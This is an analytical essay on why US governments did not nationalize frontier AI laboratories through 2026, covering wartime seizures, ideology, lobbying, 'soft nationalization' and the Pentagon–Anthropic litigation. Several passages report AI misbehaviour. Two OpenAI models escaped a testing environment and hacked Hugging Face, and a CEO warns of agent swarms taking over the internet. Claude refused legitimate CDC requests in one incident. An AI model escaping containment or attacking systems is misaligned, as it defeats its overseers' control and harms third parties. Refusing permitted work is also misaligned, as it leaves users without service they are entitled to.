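| Companies in labor disputes, 1941–45 | Strikes and defiance of labor rulings | At first the president's general powers; from June 1943 the War Labor Disputes Act | From one week (a General Cable plant) to three and a half years (an Illinois railroad) | Yes |
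| Airport screening | The attacks of September 11 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, November 2001 | Still in place in 2026 | Mostly no, though airports could apply to return to contractors after two years |

A typical takeover began during a war or an attack. Officials could point to something private operators had failed to do, such as moving freight or keeping a factory open, and Congress had passed a law that allowed the government to intervene.

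Some cases fit this description badly. The telephone companies had not yet failed at anything when the government took them over. The government also seized three plants in 1941, before Pearl Harbor, without citing any statute, according to a table attached to Justice Felix Frankfurter's Supreme Court opinion in the steel case. Roosevelt's orders relied on the companies' defense contracts and on the government's ownership of materials or equipment in the plants. Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during a war but without legal authority, and lost in court. A president could therefore seize a factory in an emergency, but after 1952 he could not count on keeping control of it without Congress's approval.

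Emergencies mattered most because they won votes in Congress. Proposals for public ownership of the telegraph failed in peacetime for more than 40 years, and then the House approved a wartime version almost unanimously. Congress wanted to return to a peacetime economy just as quickly. According to a U.S. Senate study of emergency powers, the country abandoned nearly all its wartime agencies after 1918, and in 1920 the House voted 343–3 to repeal 60 laws that had given the president extra powers.

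An emergency doesn't guarantee a takeover. In 2020 hospitals ran short of masks and ventilators, and President Trump called himself a wartime president. That April, Waxman and Weitzman complained that he had been slow to use even the powers over industry that Congress had already given him. He eventually used them on General Motors, but he did not take over any manufacturer.

### From ChatGPT to the attack on Hugging Face

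OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within months politicians were holding hearings on language models. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but Congress did not create one. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before release, and in October President Biden issued his reporting order. The fears of 2023 were mostly about what later models might do. No laboratory had had a serious failure, so it made sense for officials to begin by collecting information.

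The next shock came from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. After it released its reasoning model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, but he did not bring back Biden's order, which he had revoked a week earlier. Several agencies banned DeepSeek's app from their employees' devices, and in April the administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip to China.

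Many commentators compared DeepSeek's model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led Congress to create NASA. The comparison suggests a government program more than a takeover, since NASA hired aerospace companies without nationalizing them. It was also a weak argument for either, because DeepSeek was itself a private company, reportedly working with fewer chips than its American rivals, which were still ahead.

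In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public, gave access to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software, and offered to help the government defend against such models. By early June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review.

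The government's formal response was mild. The administration withdrew a planned executive order in late May and issued a slightly different one in June. The June order allowed laboratories to voluntarily give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and it did not require licensing. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's top models later that month went further but did not affect the company's ownership.

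The Cairo Review argues that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic accepted the main premise behind state control, that some models are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products. That is true, but an official who wanted to take over the company would have needed to show that private management had failed, and Anthropic had just done roughly what a cautious government would have done with the same model.

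The July attacks were a much better case for intervention, because this time there was a real attack and a laboratory had lost control of its own systems. Two of OpenAI's most advanced models got out of a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). When Mitchell's news site asked Trump about controls, he said the administration was looking at them, but that he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China. Altman met senators the same day and told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit".

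After September 11, Congress took ten weeks to pass a law that replaced private airport screeners. Nearly five months after the July attacks, it had passed nothing that would let the government take over a laboratory. Scale explains much of the difference, since the hijackers killed almost 3,000 people and the July attacks caused no reported deaths. It was also less clear that a takeover would have helped, because the government could hire and train screeners within a year but would have needed OpenAI's researchers to make OpenAI's models safer.

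### The military operations of 2026

The United States was also fighting for part of this period. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and on February 28 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. News organizations reported that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in both operations. The fighting and the military's use of AI in it would have given a president a better argument than a year earlier for invoking the old laws on seizing plants in wartime.

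On February 27, 2026, the day before the bombing began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its limits on military use. Earlier wartime governments had sometimes seized suppliers that did not meet their demands, rather than cutting them off. Frankfurter's table includes the Mosler Safe Company of Ohio, which the War Department took over in 1918 for failing to fill a compulsory order.

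The military could replace Claude because it had an alternative in OpenAI and a transition period to make the switch. By contrast, a strike at the steel mills would have cut off most of the country's steel, and the railroads of 1917 had no substitute. The military never ran short of AI models in 2026, so the fighting made the quarrel over contract terms more urgent but gave officials little reason to want a laboratory of their own.

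The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward running the laboratories much more closely, or even taking them over: military dependence on their models, a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, an advance that officials learn about too late, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. By the end of 2026 the military was using the models in combat and Mythos had shown dangerous abilities, but the government had not taken over any laboratory.

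| Event | Was a war or attack under way? | Had private operation failed? | Did Congress authorize a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek's model, January 2025 | No | No, though a Chinese rival had nearly caught up | No |
| Operations in Venezuela and Iran, from January 2026 | Yes | No, models remained available | No |
| Mythos, April 2026 | No | No, Anthropic held the model back | No |
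| Attacks by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Yes, though by a company's own software | Yes | No |

None of these events met all the conditions of a typical takeover, but the last column is weaker evidence than the others. Congress voted for the telephone takeover within three weeks of seeing the bill, so the lack of a law may mean only that lawmakers did not think the situation was serious enough to need one.

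### Predictions of a government project

Some people had expected the government to do much more. In the best-known forecast, the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could be trusted to protect or control machines smarter than people. He expected attitudes to change as they had in the early weeks of Covid-19, when governments that had ignored the threat suddenly did things that had seemed unthinkable a month before.

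Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed by December 2026, so the forecast could still come true. He correctly predicted that Washington would begin to treat the leading models as a security matter, and roughly when. But his account also depends on alarm turning into control quite suddenly, which did not happen after the July attacks. His prediction was also looser than people sometimes make it sound. He thought the laboratories might join the project more or less voluntarily, and that the result could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which could leave every company with its existing owners.

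In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse), but its proposal was closer to a subsidy than to a government laboratory. The Commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The companies would have received more money and work and kept the same owners.

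Congress did not create the program. The administration made the same comparison in November 2025, when Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to scientific research. The mission uses the department's supercomputers and data, and partners with AI companies.

A few lawmakers put the word "nationalization" into bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. The department would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which could include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". According to the Cairo Review, the same phrase appears in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican,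 and is an early sign of contingency planning.

Under this wording, officials would have studied a takeover and reported back, and Congress would have had to pass another law before anyone could carry one out. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026, and no president had a law for AI like the 1916 law on the railroads. Congress passed that law before the United States was at war, so Wilson could use it as soon as the trains stopped moving.

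### Who decides what counts as an emergency

In September 2026 the people running the laboratories tried to persuade the government that an emergency was coming. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that cited the July attacks and called for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk also asked for more government oversight.

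Trump answered on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", according to Business Standard. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that companies were begging for regulation and suspected a "Trojan horse". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries replied that the danger was real and that Congress needed to act. Speaker Mike Johnson expected the companies to meet at the White House and warned against red tape.

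Trump was generally willing to declare emergencies. In 2025 he had declared one over the country's energy supply and another over its trade deficits, which were decades old. If he had wanted control of a laboratory, he could have justified calling the July attacks a national emergency much more easily. In 1918 Burleson, who had wanted control of the telephones for years, used the threat of a strike to get it. Trump had actual attacks to cite, and the heads of the laboratories themselves were warning of worse, but he chose to play the attacks down.

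The lack of an emergency still explains a good deal. It fits the timing better than cost does, because it applies both to the early 2020s, when the laboratories were cheap, and to 2026. It also helps explain why Congress never voted on a takeover. But it can't have stopped an administration from trying, and by the second half of 2026 the lack of an emergency was partly the administration's own choice. Trump gave his reason in another post on the same day, writing that the United States was leading every other country in AI by a lot, so "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

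## Did belief in free markets, or the companies' political influence, prevent a takeover?

Governments have also nationalized industries without a war, an attack or a bankruptcy, because the ruling party believed in public ownership and had promised it to voters. No such party governed the United States between 2020 and 2026. Officials may have left the laboratories alone because they thought private companies run things better than the state. Or the companies may have had enough money and political allies in Washington that nobody seriously proposed a takeover.

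### Nationalization as a political program

Britain's Labour Party committed itself to common ownership of industry in its 1918 constitution. Its 1945 election manifesto listed what it would nationalize, including the Bank of England, fuel and power, inland transport, and iron and steel. Labour won 393 of 640 seats and nationalized the Bank in 1946, the coal mines at the start of 1947 and the railways a year later, followed by electricity, gas and, in February 1951, steel. By then the nationalized industries employed more than two million people.

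Some of Britain's postwar nationalizations required little ideology. The mines and railways were worn out, and the government had already controlled both during the war. Winston Churchill, who led the opposition, said that nationalizing the Bank of England raised no matter of principle. Steel is a better example of ideology driving a takeover, because the industry was profitable and the Conservatives fought the bill hard. Labour cut the House of Lords' power to delay laws from two years to one, largely to get the steel bill through. The Conservatives returned to office in 1951 and sold most of the steel companies back to private investors.

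In France the Socialists and Communists agreed in 1972 on a joint program that named the companies they would nationalize. François Mitterrand, the Socialist leader, won the presidency in May 1981, and his party won the parliamentary elections a month later. His government then took over five industrial groups, among them the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, and dozens of banks. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws, rejected the first version of the nationalization law in January 1982 because it paid shareholders too little, so the government raised the price and passed the law within a month. The government went ahead even though investors had been moving money out of France since the election and the franc had lost value.

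These examples show that a government with a long-standing plan and a secure majority can nationalize large, working companies in peacetime. Neither American party had such a plan. Their 2024 platforms did not propose public ownership of AI companies, and the few politicians who took up the idea in 2026 had to develop it from scratch.

### The turn to privatization

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold British Telecom in 1984, British Gas in 1986 and British Airways in 1987. A conservative government took office in France in 1986 and within a year sold Saint-Gobain and the bank Paribas, both nationalized in 1982. Tony Blair persuaded Labour to drop common ownership from its constitution in 1995. Labour returned to nationalization in the December 2019 election, promising to take over part of BT, British Telecom's successor, and provide free broadband. It suffered its worst defeat since 1935.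 Brexit explains much of that result, but the defeat can't have encouraged supporters of state ownership of technology companies.

The US government had owned few companies, so it had less to privatize. The internet probably did more than privatization to shape how American officials thought about software. Federal money paid for the early research and networks, but in 1995 the National Science Foundation closed its main network and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Two years later the Clinton administration adopted the principle that the private sector should lead. Both parties came to treat private leadership as normal. In November 2020 the Trump White House told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper AI innovation.

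The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a survey in which a large majority of leading finance economists thought that government equity stakes harm companies. An official who proposed buying a laboratory in 2021 or 2023 would have gone against 40 years of policy and the views of most economists.

### The case against public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the fullest version of this case in June 2026. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and shares or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization, and he rejects both for the same reason. He argues that nobody knows in advance which company or technical approach will succeed, and that an industry finds out through competition. Some of the leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years earlier. If the government owned part of the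 industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which companies deserved support, and the companies would put their effort into pleasing officials.

Thierer relies heavily on the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose in the 1970s to run the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn had argued that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to protect the companies already in it, and he concluded that the Board could not be fixed. Carter and Congress abolished it. The Board's history is good evidence about regulators but weaker evidence about state ownership, because American airlines were private companies throughout. Thierer also credits the internet's success to private experimentation without mentioning the federal money behind its early networks.

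Thierer's argument about speech applies more specifically to AI. People ask chatbots about politics, and a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change the answers. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government willing to do that might well interfere with a model's political answers too.

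David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, raised the same fear when he attacked Senator Sanders's bill to give the government half-ownership of the AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks told fellow conservatives a government AI could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and make public benefits depend on approved behavior. He saw little point in beating China if the United States ended up with a Chinese-style system. But he also blamed the companies' chief executives for frightening people with predictions of mass unemployment, and said he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on them.

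Later the same day Trump told reporters that he had spoken to all the companies about a partnership in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Sacks's warning evidently had not turned him against the idea of shares.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a more practical argument against the government taking stakes in the big AI companies. Asked about the idea on television on September 16, 2026, he said "I hope not", BOL News reported. He argued that the leading companies had grown into some of the largest in the world and that the government should not get in the middle. He had negotiated for the Pentagon during its February dispute with Anthropic and also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives, so he was unlikely to be defending the companies out of friendship.

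Michael's position conflicts less with the administration's stake in Intel than it first seems to, because Intel was in trouble and the laboratories were not. Someone can believe that the state should support a struggling manufacturer and leave a thriving company alone, but that is a judgment about particular companies and has little to do with a general belief in free markets. His "I hope not" also suggests that he thought the question was still open.

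### Calls for a takeover, and predictions of one

The journalist Spencer Ackerman published one of the few unqualified calls for nationalization in October 2026. He argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and that the public has to take it from them as a matter of sovereignty. When readers took his column for a bailout proposal, he reposted it with a new preface, which says the owners should get nothing and names the Defense Production Act as the means (Ackerman 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*).

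The legal argument fails because the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires payment. Ackerman is also unfair to Anthropic. He cites a draft bill, backed by the company, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and presents this as permission to hurt up to 50. But a threshold for emergency powers does not make smaller harms legal, and California's 2025 AI law uses the same number to define a catastrophic risk.

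Ackerman's political argument is stronger. One of Anthropic's senior researchers had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and it is hard to justify letting a private company take that risk on the public's behalf. A supporter of private ownership would have to argue either that the estimate is wrong or that officials would manage the danger worse, and Ackerman spends little time on the second argument.

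Public ownership had been out of American politics for so long that even its advocates were relearning its history. Ackerman, who wrote that he wanted the American left to "get comfortable talking about taking industries away from their oligarchs", admitted that he had not known about France's large payments to shareholders in the 1980s until a reader told him.

Socialists also disagreed with each other about nationalization. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, supports going further than Sanders's proposal for half-ownership. Jacobin also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which describes AI as a tool for cheapening labor and concentrating power and argues that a change of owner would not alter this.

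In March 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, warned that the technology industry would provoke nationalization if it abolished white-collar jobs and snubbed the armed forces. Karp had an interest in saying so, since his company profits when technology firms work with the Pentagon. Futurism reported his remarks together with one from Sam Altman, who said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Altman added that this did not look very likely on the current path.

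Altman gave up nothing by making this remark, and he did not offer the government control of OpenAI. But the remark is evidence against the claim that the industry's leaders all opposed public ownership on principle. At least one of them thought there was a respectable case for it, though he continued to run a private company.

### What voters said

Poll results vary widely with the question asked. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is the most useful because it asked about AI companies directly. Verasight told only a random half of its sample that the proposal came from Sanders. Wilkins's *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*, a Spanish version of a CNBC story, reports the channel's July 2026 poll on public stakes in companies generally. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked about Intel just after the government took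 its stake.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Favor or oppose the government receiving 10 percent of Intel, "a financially troubled maker of computer chips", in exchange for about $9 billion in grants? | 43% favor, 38% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026, Sanders named | 841 adults | Support or oppose a bill making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public"? | 64% support |
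| Verasight, June 2026, "a Senator" | 849 adults | Same | 69% support |
| CNBC, July 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Is it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies? | 19% yes, 49% no, 32% undecided |

Verasight asked about a fund that belongs to the public, without mentioning the government, and did not let respondents answer "not sure". Both choices probably raised support. CNBC asked about the federal government in the abstract, let respondents say they were unsure, and found less than a third as much support. The five-point difference between the two halves of Verasight's sample is within the margin of error, so Sanders's name may not have mattered much overall, though it seems to have mattered more to Republicans. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans supported the proposal when it came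 from an unnamed senator, and 48 percent did when it was attributed to Sanders.

None of these polls included a question about whether the government should run a laboratory. A September 2026 poll of Democratic voters came closer, and People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. The think tank campaigns for public ownership and commissioned the poll, which left out Republicans and independents.

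Public opinion had become friendlier to the state by 2026. Fox News' *Socialism gaining ground among voters* reports that 38 percent of voters thought a move toward socialism would be good for the country, up from 18 percent in 2010, although 61 percent thought it would be bad. In June 2026, 52 percent called big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019, while 47 percent said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. A president who wanted to take over a laboratory in 2026 would have faced a divided public, and perhaps a sympathetic one if he had described the plan as Sanders did.

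### Lobbying, campaign money and officials from the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied little at first. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, on issues ranging from antitrust to child safety.

Campaign money was much larger. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favor safety rules. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main fundraising group, and Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to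 help elect Trump in 2024.

Many of the officials came from the technology industry. Sacks was a venture capitalist who kept investments in AI-related companies under ethics waivers while he advised the president on AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael had been an executive at Uber. In June 2026 Trump appointed Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, to a Pentagon policy board. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick complains that technology investors raged against Biden's mild AI policies but kept quiet when Trump asked for shares in the companies. Sacks is an exception, but Masnick has a point about the others, whose hostility to government apparently depended on who ran it.

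None of this shows that the money prevented a takeover. American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they discuss, but not what they ask for. They also had no takeover bill to oppose until 2026.

Companies threatened with nationalization can resist very publicly. In 1949, Britain's Labour Party added sugar to the list of industries it planned to nationalize. The refiner Tate & Lyle campaigned against the plan with a cartoon sugar lump called Mr. Cube, which appeared on sugar packets and delivery trucks across the country. Labour's majority fell to five seats in the 1950 election, and it dropped the plan. Historians can argue about whether Mr. Cube or the small majority saved the company. The AI companies had no reason to run such a campaign before 2026, which suggests that they did not feel threatened but does not show much about how they would have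 fared against a takeover attempt.

The companies also lost fights they cared about. In 2025 much of the industry wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though Anthropic opposed the ban. The Senate removed the measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. If good relations with the White House had kept laboratories private, Anthropic should have been in the most danger. The administration cut it off from federal contracts and restricted its models, but did not try to take it over.

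Companies may not need to lobby to prevent a takeover. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that governments in market economies depend on business for jobs and growth, so officials avoid frightening investors without being asked. Trump's remark about the golden goose fits this argument well. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 38 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, as Futurism noted, though others dispute the figure. But the argument fits 2021 badly, because the laboratories were then a tiny part of the economy. Mitterrand also nationalized companies even though he could see money leaving the country.

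Influence of this kind is hard to detect, but Matthew Crenson found it in a 1971 study of air pollution by comparing two similar cities. East Chicago, Indiana, passed a smoke law in 1949. Neighboring Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, and Crenson concluded that officials there had held back with very little open pressure from the company. Researchers can't make the same comparison for a takeover because the United States has only one federal government, and its internal records are mostly closed. The public cannot request Biden's presidential papers until 2030, so nobody outside can yet say whether his staff discussed a takeover and, if they did, why they dropped it.

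### What each administration was willing to own

Biden's officials wanted more oversight of AI than Trump's did, but neither administration sought to own a laboratory. The most specific claim that Biden's staff wanted more than oversight comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. In December 2024 he said officials had told him that AI would be limited to two or three large companies working closely with the government, and that he should not bother funding startups. Former officials disputed his account. Even if it is accurate, those companies would have remained privately owned.

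A shared belief in private enterprise could explain why two very different administrations both chose not to nationalize a lab, at least up to 2024. But a general aversion to state ownership cannot explain why the second Trump administration did not take over OpenAI or Anthropic. By July 2026 it had made about 30 deals for stakes in companies, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count, and the president was openly considering more in AI.

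Free-market politicians have also given up their principles quickly when they thought they had to. Edward Heath's government nationalized Rolls-Royce in 1971. In September 2008 George W. Bush's administration took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and of AIG, and Bush later said he had abandoned free-market principles to save the free-market system. Belief in markets makes politicians slower to intervene, but it has rarely stopped them once a large company was about to collapse.

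A narrower belief, that the government may own shares in a company but should not run it, survived into 2026. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in August 2025 that the government did not plan to interfere in the companies it had invested in, according to The Washington Times (2025). Michael's dislike of putting government "in the middle" is close to this belief, and so is Trump's answer to TIME, in which he ruled out nationalization but not shares. This version of the ideological explanation best fits the second Trump administration, though officials did not hold to it strictly, as their intervention over US Steel's Illinois plant showed.

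## Could governments get what they wanted without owning the laboratories?

Officials who were willing to own shares in companies but not to run them may also have had little to gain from running an AI laboratory. A government can try to use a model, keep it from an adversary or check it for dangers through contracts, rules and threats, without owning the company. If those methods worked well enough, officials had no need to propose a takeover.

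### The soft nationalization thesis

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would gradually gain control over frontier AI laboratories while leaving them in private ownership, a process they called soft nationalization. They expected officials to respond to each new security concern with another measure or two, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

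They reasoned that Washington, which for decades has treated military and technological superiority as a necessity, would want a say over AI once models affected cyberattacks, weapons or the balance of power with China. It would have no security reason to control other uses, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, but a takeover would make it responsible for those too, after a long legal and political fight. Measures aimed only at the security uses would be easier, so officials would try them first.

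Cheng and Katzke also doubted that a takeover was practical at the biggest companies. Google and Meta build their models into the rest of their business, so a government that wanted only the laboratory would have to separate it from a working company.

They listed 13 kinds of measures in four groups. The table pairs each group with the closest thing the US government had done by December 2026.

| Group | What the government could do | Closest American case |
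|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitor a laboratory, help to run it or draw it into government projects | Voluntary access to new models before release |
| Operations | Restrict what a laboratory trains, whom it serves, for which uses and with how much computing power | The June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's top models |
| Security | Vet staff, classify research or require stronger protection against hackers | Security clearances for laboratories that do classified work |
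| Finance | Take shares, or tax the companies' profits in a special way | Talks about small stakes, with no purchase |

An early critic thought Cheng and Katzke had treated AI too much like an ordinary technology. The critic argued that if officials became really frightened of superintelligence, they would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles, leading to a takeover or something indistinguishable from one. The reply was that politicians were much less worried than AI researchers, might need three to five years to catch up, and would try milder measures in the meantime. Nobody could settle this by the end of 2026, because the president was still calling the danger a hoax.

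The more basic problem is that the thesis is hard to disprove. Reporting rules, contracts, lawsuits and share purchases all count as steps toward control, so almost anything a government does seems to confirm it. The thesis can be tested when officials ask a laboratory for something specific and either get it or don't. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two limits

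The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, is the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

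Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not see what military users typed into it, change it or switch it off.

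In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which offers AI tools to Pentagon staff. The Pentagon asked for a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Anthropic believed surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

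Pentagon officials said publicly that they had no interest in doing either, but they objected to a supplier having a say in the matter. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

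The two threats contradicted each other, as Lin later pointed out, because the DPA is for companies the country cannot do without, and a supply-chain-risk designation is for companies it cannot trust. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

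The government never carried out the DPA threat. Officials did not fully explain why, but Hegseth's remark about other suppliers probably explains most of the decision. A DPA order would have tied the military to a company it distrusted, and the order's legal basis would have been doubtful if it required retraining. Dropping Anthropic was simpler, as long as another supplier could do the work.

The two sides kept talking even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

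### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on March 9.

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the usual procedures for banning a contractor. The older is Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive. Lawfare argued that the government did not need such a law to stop buying from a company. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

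Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government's evidence was also thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it himself while negotiating with the company.

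Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After the company showed that it could not do this, the government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin concluded that the officials had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The government's lawyers also conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with the company.

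The case about the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, pressed Anthropic's lawyer hard at the May 19 hearing. Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on September 25.

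The 2018 law made this possible because it covers the risk that a supplier might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

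| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the judges thought the Pentagon had acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was an immediate ban without advance notice acceptable? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent and the lack of notice did no harm |
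| Effect | Blocks that designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' business | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work |

The two rulings on the legal definition can both stand because the laws are worded differently. The appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning on this point without rejecting it (Mondaq, 2026). But the judges flatly disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

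The timing cannot settle that disagreement, because Amodei refused the clause and criticized it in the same public statement. The scale of the response is better evidence, and it supports Lin's view. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually stops buying, but Hegseth also tried to stop thousands of other companies from buying. The appeals court's explanation is more convincing for the narrower step of removing Claude from military systems, which the Pentagon might well have done even if Amodei had kept quiet.

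Anthropic could have trained a later version of Claude to refuse military tasks, but the Pentagon tested each version before using it and could have rejected that one, which weakens the argument about training. In the California case, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

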